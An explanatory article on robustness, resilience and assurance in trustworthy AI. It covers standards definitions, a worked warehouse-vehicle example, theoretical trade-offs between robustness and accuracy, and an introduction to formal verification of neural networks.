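# Robustness and resilience in the assurance of trustworthy AI

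## What robustness, resilience and assurance mean

Robustness and resilience are two of the properties that make an artificial intelligence (AI) system trustworthy. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change. Resilience is its ability to withstand disruption, degrade safely where it must, and return to normal function. Assurance is the process of using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system has a stated property. All three matter most where errors can hurt people, as in healthcare or transport. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness.

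An error in ordinary software, such as a payroll program that miscalculates a salary, is usually a bug that a programmer can fix. A model that learns its task from examples makes some errors even when nothing is broken. ISO/IEC 25059, the international standard that sets out a quality model for AI systems, treats a certain error rate as normal for machine learning (ISO/IEC, 2023). It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model's error rate still matches its developers' measurements after the lighting, the users or the hardware change than to ask whether the model is free of errors.

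A driverless warehouse vehicle can illustrate how the terms differ. It carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A camera on its front sends images to a neural network, a model trained on labelled pictures to recognise people. When the network detects a person in the vehicle's path, the vehicle brakes.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

A worker who crosses the aisle in front of this vehicle without looking up trusts it. Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it for poor reasons, such as that the vehicle has never hit anyone they know or that the manager seemed confident. Trustworthiness is a property of the vehicle. TS 5723 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A vehicle that would brake for everyone still falls short of this definition if its makers ran no tests and kept no records, because nobody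 else can check that it would brake.

Assurance provides evidence for checking claims about a system. The evidence may be a mathematical proof that the network meets a property for every input in a defined set (formal verification), test results, or a log from the warehouse floor. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence to a claim about the system.

Some organisations use "assurance" more widely. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research organisation MITRE, uses MITRE's definition of assurance as finding, judging and managing risk over the whole life of an AI system. This includes redesigning the vehicle as well as judging it. The narrower meaning, justified confidence in a stated property, separates making the vehicle robust from showing somebody else that it is. A developer can train a network on thousands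 of dim images and still have no evidence of how well it works in dim light.

### Reliability and security

Reliability and security are closely related to robustness and resilience, and many documents group them together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all four terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

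Reliability, as defined in TS 5723 and adopted by NIST, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the vehicle runs for 2,000 hours under normal lighting and never misses a person, its owner has good evidence that it is reliable in that light. But that record provides almost no evidence of how the vehicle will perform when half the lamps fail, which is a matter of robustness.

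NIST again takes its definition of robustness from TS 5723, which describes a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST extends this to unanticipated uses and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise harm to people. This addition brings the meaning of robustness closer to that of resilience. A vehicle that slows to a crawl in poor visibility gives up some performance to protect people, which is a loss of robustness under the TS 5723 definition alone.

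Security is protection against unauthorised access and use. Its usual aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean that outsiders cannot read protected information, alter it, or block authorised users from reaching it. A thief who copies the neural network from the vehicle breaches its security, even if the vehicle still brakes correctly. NIST describes security as including resilience and adding protocols to avoid, resist and recover from attacks. Including resilience in security works for disruptions caused by attackers, but it fits less well for others, such as a lens cracking with age.

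### Where official frameworks place the two properties

NIST lists robustness under "valid and reliable" and resilience under "secure and resilient". Other bodies group these concepts differently. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made "technical robustness and safety" one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 ethics guidelines. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines that relates these requirements to EU data-protection law, lists four parts of this one: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. One of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, which covers most of what NIST splits between robustness and resilience.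 ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, as does *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), a draft second edition that the European standards committee CEN put out for comment.

| Framework | Place of robustness | Place of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | "Valid and reliable" | "Secure and resilient" |
| European Commission expert group, 2019 guidelines | "Technical robustness and safety" | Same requirement, through resilience to attack and a fallback plan |
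| OECD, Principle 1.4 | "Robustness, security and safety" | No separate entry; "robustness" includes overcoming adverse conditions |
| ISO/IEC 25059, first edition | Part of reliability | One of the conditions under robustness |
| CEN, draft second edition of 25059 | Part of reliability | No entry; fault tolerance and recoverability come under reliability, "fail safe" under safety |

Definitions also differ across the wider literature. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports and found many definitions that conflicted with one another or with established standards. When they matched their own list of concepts to NIST's headings, they placed "robust" under both "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". They placed "resilient" under their own categories of effective, secure and safe. Two suppliers can therefore both promise a "robust" vehicle when one means that its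 detector works in dim light and the other means that the vehicle can survive a camera failure.

ISO/IEC defines robustness more strictly, as the degree to which a system keeps its functional correctness (the rate at which it gives right results) "under any circumstances". On a literal reading, every camera system falls short somewhere, because no camera finds a person in total darkness. The phrase "degree to which" makes the definition workable, but someone still has to choose the circumstances and the degree.

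The definitions above come from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and their wording may change. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework, as its web version now notes, and to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

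### Withstanding and recovering

NIST defines resilience in two ways. It first describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events, or can keep its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A few lines later, it defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event".

A system can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose a vehicle brakes to a halt whenever its camera fails and harms no one, but needs a technician and half a day to start again. It withstands the fault but recovers badly. Another vehicle restarts its camera in two seconds and keeps driving at 2 metres per second in the meantime. It recovers quickly, but it doesn't withstand the fault safely because it travels 4 metres blind.

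To test whether a system withstands a disturbance, testers measure how much function remains while the disturbance lasts and whether the loss is safe. To test whether it recovers, they have to end the disturbance, time the recovery, and compare the system's later performance with a baseline from before the fault. The baseline is easy to forget, but without it testers can miss an incomplete recovery. A vehicle that moves again after a repair, for example, may have a slightly tilted camera and a lower detection rate than before the fault.

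A system often needs help with either task, from other components or from people. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system in use and signals when the system's inputs or outputs are unreliable. The system then switches to a fallback, which is a simpler or safer mode. The warehouse vehicle's fallback is to stop. The OECD principle calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that misbehaves. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, accepts a handover to a human operator as a way to achieve robustness (ISO/IEC, 2025). In that case, tests need to check whether the system notices the trouble in time, since the network itself may have stopped working well.

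Both of NIST's definitions use the word "unexpected", but in any test, testers can cause only the faults they have thought of. Good results support a claim about those faults. A claim that the system will also cope with real surprises needs a separate argument.

### Four kinds of disturbance

A disturbance is any change that a system may meet, and its origin largely decides what a test has to imitate.

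Natural noise comes unintentionally from the surroundings or the sensor. On the vehicle's camera, it appears as grain in a dim image, motion blur or dust. The ISO/IEC draft gives equivalents in other fields, such as power-line interference in a heart trace or distant voices behind a person speaking. Because nobody chooses the noise, testers can sample it and report the system's average performance.

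Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. To say whether the new data are within the intended range, a developer first has to describe the operating domain, the range of conditions and inputs the system is designed for. The same draft gives the example of a speech recognition system designed for German as spoken in Germany. A poor microphone is a disturbance inside that domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the system on Austrian speakers can still be worthwhile, because users then know what to expect if they try it with Austrian German.

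A shift can do damage without bringing in anything new. Say that the vehicle's network detects 99.98% of people who are walking and 99.0% of people who are crouching. If 5% of the people it meets are crouching, the overall rate is

0.95 × 99.98% + 0.05 × 99.0% ≈ 99.93%.

During stocktaking, when 40% of them crouch at the lower shelves, the rate becomes

0.60 × 99.98% + 0.40 × 99.0% ≈ 99.59%.

Misses rise from about 7 to about 41 in every 10,000 encounters only because the mixture of postures has changed. The network is the same, and neither posture is new to it.

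An attacker looks for the input that does the most harm. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, for instance by means of a printed pattern on a jacket that hides its wearer from the model. A model's average performance on random noise is a poor guide to its performance under attack, because an attacker can compute a pattern that chance would produce only once in a billion images. Any statement about attacks therefore needs a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can do. Attackers can also tamper with the examples that a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. On the security page of its *AI Research* site, last updated in August 2026, NIST acknowledges that existing guidance cannot fully address evasion (attack by adversarial example) and several other attacks on machine learning.

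Component failure means that part of the system stops working or works wrongly. The part may be the camera, the brakes, or software far from the model, such as a data pipeline or an outside service. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that failures can arise from interactions between components, which makes it hard to know whether testing the model alone is enough.

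The same image can belong to more than one of these kinds. A grey smear across the lens may be dust or paint that somebody put there. The two are identical to the network, but they differ for the tester because dust settles by chance, while a saboteur chooses where to put the paint.

### The parts of a robustness claim

Because "robust" means little on its own, its meaning should be spelled out in each case. Owotogbe and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners about what a robustness audit should cover, take the idea of a robustness claim from earlier research. This is a statement that a named system will keep a stated behaviour under stated disturbances, to a stated standard (the acceptance criterion). Their example is a claim that an image classifier will keep a minimum accuracy when testers add Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel that follow a bell curve) at a stated severity.

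Naming the system means specifying what it includes. Worn brakes, for example, are relevant to a claim about a vehicle but not to one about its neural network. The version also matters, because evidence for one installation does not automatically carry over to another. The ISO/IEC draft warns that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and therefore its robustness.

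The behaviour also needs to be defined carefully. Depending on the case, the output should either stay exactly the same under disturbance or change within limits. For the vehicle, "detects people" is too weak a claim, because a detector that reports a person in every image would satisfy it and the vehicle would never move. A usable claim also limits needless stops.

A robustness claim needs to specify the type and severity of the disturbance, because evidence about one condition does not establish robustness under another. A network that works on grainy images may still fail on foggy ones. Disturbances can also occur together, so the ISO/IEC draft calls for testing meaningful combinations as well as each disturbance alone.

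The acceptance criterion is the threshold a result must meet for a claim to count as supported. The draft requires testers to fix it before the test. Otherwise, a team that measures 97% could then set the threshold at 97%. The criterion can either limit the drop in performance or set a minimum level. A detector that falls from 90% to 89.9% in dim light passes almost any limit on the drop, even though it already missed one person in ten. Where people can get hurt, a minimum is the safer choice. How high to set it depends on values as much as on measurement, and NIST leaves the exact thresholds to human judgement.

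### Two claims for the warehouse vehicle

These figures are invented, but their order of magnitude is reasonable. The vehicle travels at up to 2 metres per second. It needs half a second to process an image and apply the brakes, so at top speed it covers 1 metre before it starts to slow down. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. The vehicle therefore travels 3 metres between capturing an image in which the network finds a person and stopping. If the person is at least 4 metres away when the camera captures that image, the vehicle stops with at least 1 metre to spare. Illumination in the aisles is normally 300 lux, but it falls to 50 lux when some of the lamps fail.

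The robustness claim reads:

> With its installed camera and version 1 of its network, the vehicle detects a standing, walking or crouching person in its path from at least 4 metres away in at least 99.9% of encounters, and makes no more than one needless stop per hour. These limits hold when lighting falls from 300 to 50 lux, when dust covers up to 5% of the lens, and when both happen together.

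Whether 99.9% is good enough depends on what else protects people. With 200 encounters a day in these conditions, it allows about one miss every five days. That might be tolerable if a pressure-sensitive bumper stops the vehicle on light contact, but it would be reckless if the camera were the only safeguard. The claim also doesn't cover attacks, or clothing that was absent from the network's training data. Those need further claims, with evidence to support them.

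The resilience claim starts where the camera stops being useful:

> When the camera's images freeze, go dark or stop arriving while the vehicle is moving, the vehicle comes to rest within 3 metres in at least 99.9% of trials and stays at rest while the fault lasts. It passes its start-up check and returns to normal service within 10 minutes of the repair in at least 95% of trials.

The first sentence of this claim is about withstanding a fault, and the limit of 3 metres leaves the runtime monitor half a second to detect the fault and trigger the brakes. A dark image is easy to detect, but a frozen one is harder because it shows a plausible empty aisle, and the monitor has to detect that the aisle has stopped changing while the wheels are still turning. The second sentence is about recovery, where more failures are acceptable because a vehicle that will not restart causes a delay but injures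 nobody. The weak point of recovery is the start-up check. Nobody can rerun thousands of encounters in ten minutes, so a short check on images with known answers has to replace them, and someone must show that a vehicle that passes the check detects people as well as it did before the fault.

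## Theoretical arguments about what robustness can guarantee

The two claims about the warehouse vehicle depend on the assumption that some network could satisfy them. Philosophers and mathematicians have examined that assumption without testing any particular system. They ask how much robustness a user needs, whether a classifier can be robust on every input, and how much accuracy a network must lose and how much larger it must be to become robust.

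### When a good record is not enough

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) argues that a long record of right answers is not a sufficient reason to trust a system. Its opening example is a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The images of infected patients come from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, and the collections differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The model uses these differences and does very well in tests, but the hospital would be wrong to rely on it.

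On this account, trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient for belief, which is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is correct. Knowledge requires more than a well-supported true belief. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief, and clocks are usually good evidence, but reading the same clock a minute later would have produced a false one. Epistemologists call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false. A high success rate doesn't make a belief safe. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that reports every patient as healthy is right 98% of the time, but a doctor learns nothing about an individual patient from its output.

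Robustness matters because without it an output may be right only by luck. The vehicle's 2,000 hours without a miss would be weak evidence of reliability if everyone in the warehouse had worn a yellow vest and the network had learned to detect vests. Vandenburgh asks only that a system avoid the errors that are likely where it operates, not that it resist every conceivable attack, since people still learn from what others tell them even though a skilled liar can fool almost anyone. An owner can also deal with attackers by keeping them away from the inputs. This requirement is more practical, but someone has to judge which errors are likely. Distance between pixels is a poor guide, because a patient standing a few centimetres to the left is very ordinary but changes much of the image. Most of the theorems below measure disturbances by this kind of distance.

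Some philosophers object that "trustworthy AI" is the wrong concept for this work. Trust between people involves goodwill and a readiness to return trust, which current AI systems lack. Trusting an object, as a climber trusts a rope, means no longer checking it, and those responsible for an AI system should keep checking it. A defender can reply that "trustworthy" only means that a system's outputs justify belief, to a degree that error rates can measure. The objectors answer that error rates don't show what kinds of errors a system makes. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a model in 990. The model's ten errors may include some that no doctor would make, like calling a cube a hippopotamus, and nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong. The objectors would prefer people to trust the institutions that manage the technology.

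The point about goodwill is a weak objection to the definition in TS 5723, which requires only that a system meet expectations in a verifiable way. The point about strange errors is harder to dismiss. Vandenburgh holds that people make such errors too, such as mistaking a papier-mâché façade for a barn, and that what matters is how probable they are. But a minimum detection rate of 99.9% treats all misses alike. If the vehicle misses someone in plain view under full lighting, its owner has more reason to doubt the rest of the evidence than if it misses someone behind thick dust.

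### Hornischer's no-go result

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that four conditions, each reasonable at first sight, can all hold only for trivial behaviour. One of them is that every trusted behaviour of a system is robust, which is a natural condition if trust requires robustness.

He leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined and reasons about them in a modal logic, a formal language for what holds in alternative situations. Here φ stands for a behaviour, such as "the network reports a person". The formula □φ means that the network shows φ robustly, on all relevantly similar inputs, and ◇φ means that it shows φ on at least one such input. Eφ means that it shows φ on at least one input of any kind. The other signs are ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

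| Principle | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □φ → φ | If the network shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour |
| Robustness | φ → □φ, for trustworthy φ | The network shows trustworthy behaviour robustly whenever it shows it |
| Countermodels | ¬φ → E□¬φ, for trustworthy φ | If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, it is robustly absent on some input |
| Moore-closure | If φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ | It is also trustworthy that small changes cannot trick the network into φ |

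Countermodels is a requirement that clear negative cases exist. For "reports a person", a well-lit empty aisle should be one.

The proof concerns borderline images, meaning those in which the network reports no person but reports one in some similar image.

1. Suppose that a borderline image exists. On that image, φ ∨ □¬φ is false, because the network reports no person and a small change would make it report one.
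2. By Moore-closure, φ ∨ □¬φ is itself trustworthy. By Countermodels, there must then be an image on which it is robustly false, which means that all similar images are borderline.
3. By Factivity, that image is borderline too, so the network reports a person in some image similar to it. But an image in which the network reports a person isn't borderline, which contradicts step 2.

So there are no borderline images. Given the Robustness principle, if the network reports a person in one of the images similar to a given image, it reports a person in all of them, so it has no decision boundary for that behaviour. Hornischer takes the argument from Fitch's 1963 lemma, which philosophers use to show that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

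A simpler version of the argument needs only the Robustness principle, a fixed distance within which two images count as similar, and a set of realistic images in which small steps connect any two. For example, the vehicle's camera shows a worker in a lit aisle, and the network correctly detects a person. The lamps dim in tiny steps until the image is black, the worker leaves, and the lamps brighten again on the empty aisle. Each image is similar to the one before, so if every report of a person is robust, the network must still report a person at the end. The same reasoning applies to any two images in the set, so the network must report a person in all of them or in none.

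Hornischer tests three precise notions of robustness to see which of the four principles could be dropped. Uniform robustness uses one fixed distance for all inputs. It satisfies all four principles and therefore trivialises, so he considers it too strong. Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have some range of robustness, however small. It permits interesting behaviour and violates Countermodels, because the borderline images form a thin boundary and each has some neighbours that are not borderline. But this notion is too weak, because a typical network computes a continuous score, and if it reports a stop sign whenever the score exceeds 0.9, it counts as robust however badly it was trained. Probabilistic robustness requires that most inputs drawn from around the given one, say more than 70%, show the behaviour. It can also avoid triviality by violating Countermodels, and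 he finds it promising. However, a network can meet the threshold for each of two behaviours separately without meeting it for both together.

Countermodels is the right principle to give up, and the loss is small. It can still hold for "reports a person". It fails for the contrived behaviour "cannot be tricked into reporting a person", but few buyers would need it there. The vehicle's robustness claim doesn't need the four principles, because it allows one miss in 1,000 encounters and covers only a stated range of light and dust. But a supplier's promise that every detection will survive every change below a fixed size can hold only if images of people and images of empty aisles form separate clusters with a gap between them.

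*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves another impossibility theorem, that a system cannot be both accurate and trusted and also match human reasoning on every task. The paper calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. For any system with both properties, there are tasks that a person can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. The proofs parallel Gödel's and Turing's. They do not establish whether a working system would ever encounter such a task.

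### What robustness costs in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

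With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, a classifier must use the weak features to achieve high accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but it can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label.

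For any classifier, let A be the probability that its answer goes against the weak features when the strong feature agrees with them, and B the same probability when the strong feature disagrees with them. Without an attack the weak features point to the true label, so going against them is an error:

standard error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Under attack they point to the wrong label, so going against them gives the right answer. The strong feature is still right with probability p, and in those cases it disagrees with the weak ones:

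robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A.

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, and therefore

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error.

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% standard error has at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong and weak features disagree in 5% of ordinary examples and 95% of attacked ones. With 1% standard error, a classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements, which limits its robust accuracy to a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier with 5% standard error can follow the strong feature every time and reach 95% accuracy with or without an attack. The bound holds for every possible classifier, so more training data would not help.

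Photographs may not behave like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image datasets. It defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Ratio |
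|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. All the ratios are above 2, which is enough for a robust classifier to exist. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An image has distance 0 to its own class and at least 2r to any other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still assigns it correctly. The task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this gap because its bell curves overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong.

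The reply's weak point is that the classifier needs the distance to every image that could ever belong to a class, while Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the collections. They acknowledge this and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. The networks they trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 still lost accuracy on ordinary images, which they attribute to the training methods. For the warehouse vehicle, the separation is doubtful in the cases that matter, because a worker in dark clothes at 50 lux, seen through a dusty lens, may produce nearly the same image as a shadow.

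*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the best ordinary classifier with that of the best classifier under attacks of size ε. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. This is compatible with the 19% ceiling because the theorem assumes that the data have continuous densities, while the strong feature in the earlier task takes only two values. Even a boundary that has hardly moved can also run close to many examples. The finite-data version of the theorem needs more than about ε^(−1.5d) examples in d dimensions, which is 10¹⁵ for ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions.

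*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model classifies points from bell-shaped clusters after receiving examples in its input. Training it against attacks lowers its ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

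Training against attacks can improve or reduce robustness to distribution shift. In the model analyzed in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), it helps when a misleading correlation in the data is moderate. It can still help when the correlation is strong if the feature that matters is easy to separate.

### What robustness costs in size

Solving n equations generally takes n adjustable numbers, so a network with about n parameters can fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of dimensions of each input. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If L is small, a small disturbance cannot move the output far. Apart from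 constants and logarithms, a network with p parameters that fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them warrants must have

L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. It assumes isoperimetry: a smooth function of the inputs takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, as happens with bell-curve data in many dimensions. Such a function rarely takes values near both labels, so the chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times that bound. A network with p parameters of limited size amounts to roughly eᵖ different functions, so a fit is likely to exist only if p is at least about nd/L².

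MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. About 60,000 parameters could fit them, but a smooth fit would take 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the true requirement to be lower, because realistic digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images. With 15 to 150 effective dimensions, it would be roughly 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks had at most about 1 billion at the time. They rightly call this reasoning highly speculative. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet has about 40 effective dimensions, which would give 14 million × 40 = 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached.

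Bubeck and Sellke's law assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and they show that it can fail without this limit in three-layer networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer networks of a common type don't need the limit, though the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition on the data but adds a condition on the complexity of the model. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from numerical outputs to classifiers.

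The result is much weaker without any such condition on the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), find that about n parameters may then be enough. Their general lower bound on L, of order n^(1/d), is almost no constraint for MNIST, where it is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01.

Under the law, a small network cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but a large one may still be fragile. Even a smooth fit to the training examples may not carry over to new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely has a larger error under disturbance on new data than on its training data. Robustness on the training set is therefore weak evidence of robustness in use.

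### From a theorem to a working network

Each of these theorems starts from a mathematical description of the data, and nobody has one for photographs of warehouse aisles. A theorem by Pal and colleagues shows that a robust classifier can exist only if each class is localised, meaning that most of its examples lie in a small part of the input space, and that one does exist if those parts are also far enough apart. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out that the theorem gives no way to check whether real data meet this condition. Older proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that the data are spread out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that these proofs don't apply to localised data, for which theory alone leaves open whether adversarial examples are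 inevitable.

Even if a robust network exists, developers may be unable to find it. The University of Cambridge reports that Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved in 2022 that some problems have stable and accurate networks that no algorithm can produce, however much data is available. This makes the separation argument less reassuring, because it shows only that a good classifier exists.

A supplier can still use the theorems to decide which promises not to make, such as robustness on every image, or a smooth fit from a very small network where their assumptions hold. The theorems don't show whether version 1 of the vehicle's network detects a crouching worker at 50 lux, because networks with the same theoretical limits can behave very differently. Yang and colleagues trained the same small digit-reading network with two methods. Both trained networks read 99% of ordinary digits correctly, but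 under the same attack one read 60% correctly and the other 97%. Finding such a difference requires analysing the actual network's weights or running it.

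## Formal verification: proofs about particular networks

A trained network is a long calculation that uses fixed numbers called weights. Formal verification uses these weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a set. Testing cannot do this, even for sets that look small. For example, if each of the 784 pixels in a small grey image can stay the same or become one level lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, covers them all with one calculation.

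### What a verifier computes

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), divides formal verification into three steps. A developer writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula, and runs a formal method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For the warehouse vehicle, one requirement could be that the network must score "person" above "no person" for a stored image of a crouching worker, even when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its full range.

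Verifiers usually compute a lower bound, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify*. Here, the bound is a number that the difference between the two scores cannot fall below. If the bound is above 0, the property is proved. The verifier may instead find a counterexample, an image on which the difference is negative, which anyone can check by running the network once. If the bound is negative and no counterexample turns up, the result is inconclusive. It is not evidence either way, because the network may well have the property even though the bound is too loose to show it.

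### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest bounds come from tracking the lowest and highest values each quantity in the network can take. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is the sum of the two units minus 1, and it must stay above 0. With no disturbance, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

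Suppose that each input can change by up to 0.1.

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and x₁ + x₂ is also at least 0.8.
3. Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
4. The output is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

The bound is above 0, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs with four lines of arithmetic.

With changes of up to 0.3, each unit is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the bound becomes 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The check is inconclusive, although the property still holds. Both units stay positive, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, and its true minimum is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The interval bound is too low because it uses x₂ = 0.3 for the first unit and x₂ = −0.3 for the second, which cannot both be true. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

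With changes of up to 0.6, the property really fails. The inputs x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0 are a counterexample, because they give 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2.

### Tighter bounds and branching

A better method carries formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. In the example with changes of 0.3, it keeps the first unit as x₁ − x₂ and the second as x₁ + x₂. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives the exact minimum of 0.4.

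This is harder when a unit's input z can be either positive or negative, because the range then includes ReLU's kink at 0. The verifier uses a relaxation, which replaces the exact function with a simpler region that contains it. If z lies between −0.2 and 2.2, a straight line from (−0.2, 0) to (2.2, 2.2) lies on or above the ReLU curve. The line is easy to calculate with, but at z = 0 it allows the unit's output to be as high as 0.18, when the true value is 0. Some verifiers adjust the slopes of such lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

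When a relaxation is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, which is called branch and bound. With this method, even plain intervals can prove the property in the example with changes of 0.3. When x₂ is between 0 and 0.3, the first unit is at least 0.4 and the second at least 0.7, so the output is at least 0.1. When x₂ is between −0.3 and 0, the two units' lower bounds swap, and the output is again at least 0.1. The two halves cover all cases, so the property is proved.

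In larger networks, verifiers often split on the hidden units, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, because ReLU is linear in each. If 300 units can each fall in either case, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier rules out most of them in large groups, but no known method is fast on every network. The problem is NP-complete, as are many logic puzzles. A network can encode such a puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve these puzzles quickly.

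### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup tables, and these networks became the standard test case for verifiers. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It has one output for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest output.

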